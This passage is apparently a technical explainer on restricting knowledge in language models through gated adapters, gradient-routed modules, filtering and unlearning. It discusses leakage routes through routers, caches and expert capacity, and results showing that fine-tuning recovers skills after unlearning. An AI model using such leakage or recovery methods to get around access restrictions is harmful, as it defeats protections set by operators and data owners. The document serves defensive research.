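An attack that tries to tell whether a given document was in the training data gives clearer evidence. Its score is the chance that it ranks a training document above one that wasn't used in training, so 0.5 is guessing. The attack scored 0.689 with the correct key. With a wrong key, it scored 0.503 when the protective adapter had been trained with differential privacy, which limits the influence of each training document. If the revealing adapter had noticeably affected the wrong-key responses, the score would probably have stayed further above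 0.5.

Even this result could occur if a revealing adapter ran and its output were multiplied by zero. Shaaban and Elmahallawy report no hooks, call counts or kernel traces that would rule this out. Their timing results don't rule it out either, because they measure the time taken by the extra pass that chooses an adapter. That pass adds less than 4% to the total response time.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy describe a program that activates exactly one adapter, so the other is probably skipped. Common software works this way. In Hugging Face's library, activating one adapter disables the others but leaves them in memory, according to its *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* page. If LOCKET uses such a switch, a wrong key causes the revealing adapter to be skipped, though it stays in memory. Shaaban and Elmahallawy have published their code, so another team could put hooks on both adapters and count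 how often each one runs.

The same question is open for modules that developers build into a model from the start. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with a separate small module for each restricted subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Each layer with such modules computes

h_out = Σ m_i · E_i(h_in),

where E_i is a module and m_i is 1 if the user may access it and 0 otherwise. The main module always has m_i = 1.

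Roland and colleagues judged the modules by how well the model predicted text. Its score was the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same performance. In an experiment with children's stories, they turned on the module for alien encounters and turned off the one for deadlines. The model scored 0.99 on stories about alien encounters and 0.61 on stories about deadlines, close to the 0.65 scored by a model that had never trained on deadline stories.

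These scores show that switching off a module removes most of what it contributed. Like the formula for ordinary experts, they don't show whether the program skipped the module or masked it.

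## What skipping a component does not guarantee

If an engineer puts hooks on every restricted module, sends a thousand denied requests and records no calls, she has good evidence that the software skips the modules for those requests. But a skipped module can still influence an answer through the router, the cache or other requests in the batch. And if the rest of the model has learned the same skill, closing the gate does little to restrict access to that skill.

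### Scores for experts that do not run

A router scores every expert before it selects any. It computes each score by multiplying the token's vector by a list of router parameters specific to that expert. Training usually adjusts these lists together with the experts, so the list for an expert trained on private data can contain information about that data.

Take a layer with four experts. A user may use A and B, which score 2 and 1, but not C and D, which score 3 and 0.5. The softmax divides e^score for each expert by the sum over all the experts it includes, so the weights depend on when the program excludes C and D:

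| Order of steps | Weight of A | Weight of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude C and D, then apply the softmax | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Apply the softmax to all four, then exclude C and D | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| The same, then rescale the remaining weights | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1 |

C and D don't run in any of these programs, but without rescaling, a late exclusion shrinks the layer's output to about a third of its proper size, mainly because C's score is so high. If C scored 5 instead of 3, A's weight would fall to 0.05. A hook on C would count no calls in either case, and replacing C's own weights wouldn't change the output. The engineer can find C's influence only by changing the router's parameters for C, which she would normally leave alone when testing an expert.

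Shazeer and colleagues select the top k experts before the softmax, whereas *MegaBlocks* (2022) describes a router that applies the softmax to all the scores and then selects. An operator who adds an access rule to a router like the one in *MegaBlocks* has to exclude the private experts before the softmax or rescale afterwards. Excluding them after a top-2 selection would be worse, because the router would select C and A, the rule would remove C, and B would not run.

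Huang and Singh's mask avoids this problem because it acts before the selection. The program skips the private experts, but as their formula is written, it still uses the router parameters for those experts to compute their scores, which it then overrides.

### Caches and conversation history

Cached keys and values can also bring a component's influence into a denied request. In the earlier toy example, the cache held the value (−1, 2) from a token processed with the adapter on. If the current token has the value (1, 2) and attention gives each token half the weight, the result is

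0.5 · (−1, 2) + 0.5 · (1, 2) = (0, 2).

The result would be (1, 2) if the gate had been closed from the start. If the adapter also changed the earlier token's key, the attention weights would differ too.

A server can prevent this by rejecting caches from a different access setting, as Huang and Singh's does. It then has to process the earlier text again with the gate closed, but that text may contain what the adapter contributed. If a doctor asks the hospital's model to summarize a patient's file and a receptionist later continues the conversation, the receptionist's prompt will include the summary. Even if the server discards every cached vector and skips the adapter for every token, the model can still repeat the diagnosis from that summary. The access rule therefore has to cover conversation history as well as caches.

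### Competition for places in an expert

When each expert can take only a fixed number of tokens, as in one mode of MaxText, the requests in a batch compete for places. *MegaBlocks* gives the usual formula:

expert capacity = (number of tokens / number of experts) × capacity factor.

With 8 tokens, 4 experts and a capacity factor of 1, each expert has room for two tokens. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes the standard way to assign tokens. The program goes through the batch in order and assigns every token to its first-choice expert, then goes through it again for the second choices.

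Suppose the doctor's four tokens come before the receptionist's four, and each token uses one expert. With the patient-records adapter off, one of the doctor's tokens selects public expert 2, which leaves room for one of the receptionist's. With the adapter on, the doctor's vectors change, and two of her tokens select expert 2. The expert is then full, so the receptionist's token continues without its contribution. The adapter has changed the receptionist's result without running on any of her tokens, so even a perfect record of her request would contain no calls to it.

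*Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021), which applies experts to images, introduced a rule that sorts all the tokens in a batch by their highest routing weight and assigns the highest-weighted ones to experts first. Under this rule, the doctor's tokens could displace the receptionist's even if hers came earlier in the batch.

An operator can remove this influence by giving each expert enough places for the worst case. In the *MegaBlocks* comparison, the model whose capacity grew to avoid dropping tokens also had the lowest prediction error. Alternatively, the operator can batch allowed and denied requests separately, which also stops the doctor's request from causing rounding differences in the receptionist's.

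### Skills in the shared parameters

With all these routes closed, a denied request gets only what the remaining parameters compute. Those parameters may have learned the restricted skill themselves.

In *DEMIX Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced every feed-forward block of a language model with eight experts, one for each source of training text, such as medical papers, court opinions and Reddit comments. Each document's label determined which expert it trained, so medical papers never trained the legal expert. But every document trained the same attention blocks and the same table of token vectors. They therefore wrote that removing an expert "offers no guarantee of having fully forgotten content" from its domain.

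They measured how much remained by comparing the perplexity of the full model, the same model with the matching expert disabled, and a model they trained from scratch with old books in place of that domain. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Text | Expert active | Expert disabled | Trained without the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
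| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| News sentences | 13.7 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| Average of all eight domains | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Disabling the expert raised perplexity by 10.3 on average, which is 83% of the 12.4-point gap between the full model and one trained without the domain. In six of the eight domains, the model with the disabled expert still predicted the text better than the model trained without the domain. On medical papers, it kept about a third of the full model's advantage. One would expect this if the shared parameters had learned part of the domain, though the old books may also have made the retrained models somewhat worse.

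On web pages and one collection of news articles, the model with the disabled expert did worse than the retrained one. Gururangan and colleagues take this as a sign that most domain-specific learning happens in the experts. But average performance over a domain is weak evidence about individual facts, since a model could lose nearly all its skill at predicting medical papers and still reproduce a few sentences from them.

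### Making the output independent of restricted data

Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, turned the missing guarantee into a formal condition. They divide the training data D into security domains, and a user's access policy a lists the domains that the user may draw on. A system satisfies non-interference, a term from computer security, if

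M_D(a, x) = M_D'(a, x)

for every request x and for any two datasets D and D' that agree on all the domains in a. Here M_D is the system trained on D, and its output is the full set of probabilities for possible answers.

For the hospital, this means that replacing every patient record with a different one and retraining the system would leave the probabilities of the receptionist's answers exactly the same. Because the condition concerns training data, a server that skips the patient-records adapter still violates it if the records also trained the router. Skipping isn't necessary either, since a server that runs the adapter and multiplies its result by zero can satisfy the condition.

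Tiwari and colleagues start with GPT-2 or OPT, trained on public text, and train a separate adapter for each domain on only that domain's data. They don't use a learned router. Data from every domain would shape its choices and weights, so the router could leak restricted information even if only permitted adapters ran.

Instead, the program uses BERT, a public language model, to turn the beginning of the user's text into a vector. It compares this vector with a stored average vector for each permitted domain and selects the k most similar. A correction favours domains with more training data:

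adjusted score = similarity + λ · S_n,

where S_n is domain n's share of the training examples and λ sets the strength of the correction. The program computes the share among permitted domains only. If the total included restricted domains, their size would affect the selection, much as C's score affected A's weight above.

It is easy to miss this condition in the details of a design. For large numbers of domains, Tiwari and colleagues offer a faster method that groups similar domains in advance and searches only the nearest group. The program recalculates each group's centre from the permitted domains when a request arrives, but the algorithm as written forms the groups using all the domains. New data in a restricted domain could therefore move a permitted one into a different group and change which adapters the program considers. This appears to break the paper's own definition. The simpler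 method, which compares every permitted domain, avoids the problem.

Compared with training on public data alone, the separate adapters improved perplexity by 38% on forum text and by 44–62% on code. Running the selected adapters in parallel added at most 1.9% to the response time.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) extends the separation to organizations that don't want to share their data. Each data owner trains an expert on its own closed data, and the developers combine these experts with a general one trained on public text, without training them together. Users can include or exclude an expert when they run the model, without further training. Combining the general expert with the others gave an average relative improvement of 41%, and the combined model also outperformed an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data with the same amount of computation.

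No other expert has trained on an owner's data, so withdrawing the owner's expert gives a much stronger guarantee than disabling an expert in *DEMIX Layers*, as long as the operator also removes whatever the router stores about the withdrawn expert. But if the same facts appear in public text, the general expert may have learned them there.

### Controlling where a model learns

Training each component alone gives clean separation, but the components can't learn from one another. Gradient routing is a compromise in which one model trains on all the data while the software controls which parameters learn from which text. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, implement it with a mask on the gradients:

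```
act = layer(x)
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

The function `detach` returns its input unchanged but stops gradients from passing through it. x equals `act` whether an entry of the mask is 0 or 1, so the model computes the same output. But when the entry is 0, the error on this text can't change the layer through it. A gate on a component's output, by contrast, determines what the model computes now.

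Cloud and colleagues used the method to remove a topic from a small model of children's stories. They added extra neurons to some of its layers. During training, they routed selected tokens from stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands to the new neurons, and reduced or even reversed the original neurons' learning from those tokens. Then they deleted the new neurons and briefly trained the model on the other stories to repair the damage. Deleting the neurons was likely to cause some damage because they had run on every story during training and the later layers had adapted to their output.

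They also found that routing a few labelled examples affected related text. In a larger model, they confined learning about the token "California" to one entry of the residual stream. After training, that entry was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. They call this effect absorption, and it matters for access control because nobody can label every sentence that teaches a restricted skill.

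### Training modules that can be removed

The modules of Roland and colleagues, which a user's permissions turn on and off, build on this method. Their name for it is gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. During training, the label on each batch of text determines both which modules run and which parameters learn:

| Training text | Modules that run | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | main module, sometimes with one random restricted module | everything that runs |
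| Virology | main module and virology module | virology module always, shared parameters sometimes |
| Unlabelled | all modules | everything |

The shared parameters include the main module, the attention blocks and the token vectors. Roland and colleagues control how often these parameters learn from restricted text with a setting called p_as. At 0, only the virology module learns from virology papers, while at 1 the shared parameters learn from them every time. In the main experiment with scientific data, p_as was 0.5, so the shared parameters learned from about half the restricted batches, although Anthropic's summary of the work, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes them as frozen during training on restricted text.

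Roland and colleagues tested this setting on children's stories. Their scores, called compute ratios, are again the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same performance.

| p_as | General stories | Topic, module on | Topic, module off | Module off, after fine-tuning on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Letting restricted text train the shared parameters improves the model at everything, including the topics it is supposed to lose. At p_as = 1, switching a module off still leaves a ratio of 0.89, and a little fine-tuning (further training on a small amount of text) almost closes the gap. The gate works identically in both rows, and a hook on the closed module would count no calls in either. How much skill remains depends on the training and can't be determined from a record of the operations.

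Even at p_as = 0, the ratio for a removed topic is 0.69 rather than zero, because a story about aliens consists mostly of ordinary sentences, which the model learned to predict from other stories. The ratio can also make a small difference look large, because prediction error falls slowly late in training. If the error were proportional to the number of training steps raised to the power −0.1, a model with a ratio of 0.77 would have an error only about 2.6% higher than the ordinary model's.

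The random restricted module in the first row of the training table teaches the main module to work with or without a restricted module active. Without this step, general stories scored 0.98 with all the restricted modules off but only 0.87 with one on. When a random module ran on every general batch, the score with all of them off fell to 0.79 because the main module had come to rely on them. Skipping a component can therefore also damage skills that nobody meant to restrict. Intermediate frequencies gave about 0.93 both with all the restricted modules off and with one on.

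### Comparison with filtering and unlearning

The usual standard for removing a skill is data filtering, which leaves the relevant text out of training. It requires a separate model for each combination of permitted topics. Unlearning trains a finished model further to make it worse at the topic. Roland and colleagues tested an unlearning method called MaxEnt, which pushes the model's predictions on restricted text towards random guessing.

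They also trained LoRA adapters for the restricted topics on top of a base model that had seen only general text.

To find out whether a removed skill was really gone, they fine-tuned each model on a small sample of the restricted text. In the experiment with children's stories, where GRAM used p_as = 0.3, the average compute ratios were:

| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
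|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM is close to filtering in every column, and the small differences are within the margins of error. Fine-tuning closed about 40% of the gap to the ordinary model for both methods. It closed about 90% for MaxEnt, so the skill was probably still present in that model's parameters. But improvement after fine-tuning is not in itself evidence of hidden knowledge, because the filtered models improved too, and they had no knowledge of the topic to recover.

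The DEMix model did poorly at everything, so its low scores on removed topics aren't evidence of good removal. Without a large module that learns from all the text, each expert had to learn basic language from its own share, and the restricted topics had little text. In the original DEMix study, every domain had plenty.

Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM and the LoRA adapters again came close to filtering on general, permitted and removed subjects. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of restricted text, roughly 1.3% of the amount used for that subject in full training, largely reversed the unlearning but had much less effect on the other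 methods. An attacker with more data or computing power could recover more, even from a filtered model.

GRAM needed one training run to do what filtering did in five. Its four restricted modules allow 16 combinations, and virology performance stayed the same when all four were on. When the LoRA adapters ran together, they interfered with each other and performance fell on every subject.

#### Larger models

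With the virology module on and the other three off, GRAM scored close to a filtered model on the removed subjects at every size tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with training text growing in proportion. Both fell further behind the ordinary model as size increased. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model's progress on any subject comes mostly from learning general language, while a large model learns more that it could get only from text on that subject.

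According to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, and the compute ratios only compare each model with an ordinary model of the same size. An operator who worries about what a user could do with a model needs to know its absolute ability, which the ratio doesn't give.

At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on virology, the permitted subject, was higher than the trend would suggest. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in their training code. In the smaller models, gradients from general text had leaked into the restricted modules and weakened them, and the researchers had compensated by showing the models restricted text three or four times as often. For the 5-billion-parameter run, they fixed the leak but kept the extra text. In a check at 200 million parameters, the fix alone raised the score on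 permitted subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the score on removed ones, from 0.70 to 0.69. Chance variation is also harder to rule out at the two largest sizes, which had only one training run each.

#### Missing labels

How well filtering works depends on the labels that identify restricted text. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data for models with 400 million parameters. For filtering and LoRA, they treated the unlabelled half as general text, so the base model learned the restricted subjects. For GRAM, they ran and updated all the modules on the unlabelled half.

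With every restricted module off, GRAM had a ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. It did slightly worse than filtering on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99. Absorption may explain GRAM's lower ratio on the removed subjects. Once training on labelled papers has made the virology module good at virology, the module may learn most of the virology in the unlabelled papers, so the shared parameters learn less of it. The researchers haven't tested this directly. They also changed the module sizes for this experiment, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with those from the main experiment.

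### When skipping comes close to never having trained

The warning in *DEMIX Layers* applies to models whose shared parameters learned from restricted data. If the developer kept that data separate, skipping the component can give nearly the same result as never training on the data. For a LoRA adapter on a frozen base, the results can be identical. The base is itself a filtered model, so a request that skips the adapter gets the filtered model's output, provided there are no old cache entries or other routes of influence. GRAM is less certain to match a filtered model because its shared parameters learn from part of the restricted text, but its measured results are close.

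If the hospital froze a public model, trained only the adapter on patient records, and skipped that adapter for the receptionist, it could therefore promise that her requests run on parameters the records never changed. That promise would be false if the hospital had fine-tuned the whole model on the records before adding the adapter, even if the adapter's hooks recorded no calls.

Restricting a general skill is harder than restricting a set of records. Much of virology is ordinary biology, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no way to separate a skill from permitted ones that overlap heavily with it. Their tests measure how well models predict text, not whether a user could complete a dangerous task. They also tested the models before the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, which could strengthen or weaken the separation. According to the July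 2026 post, Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.
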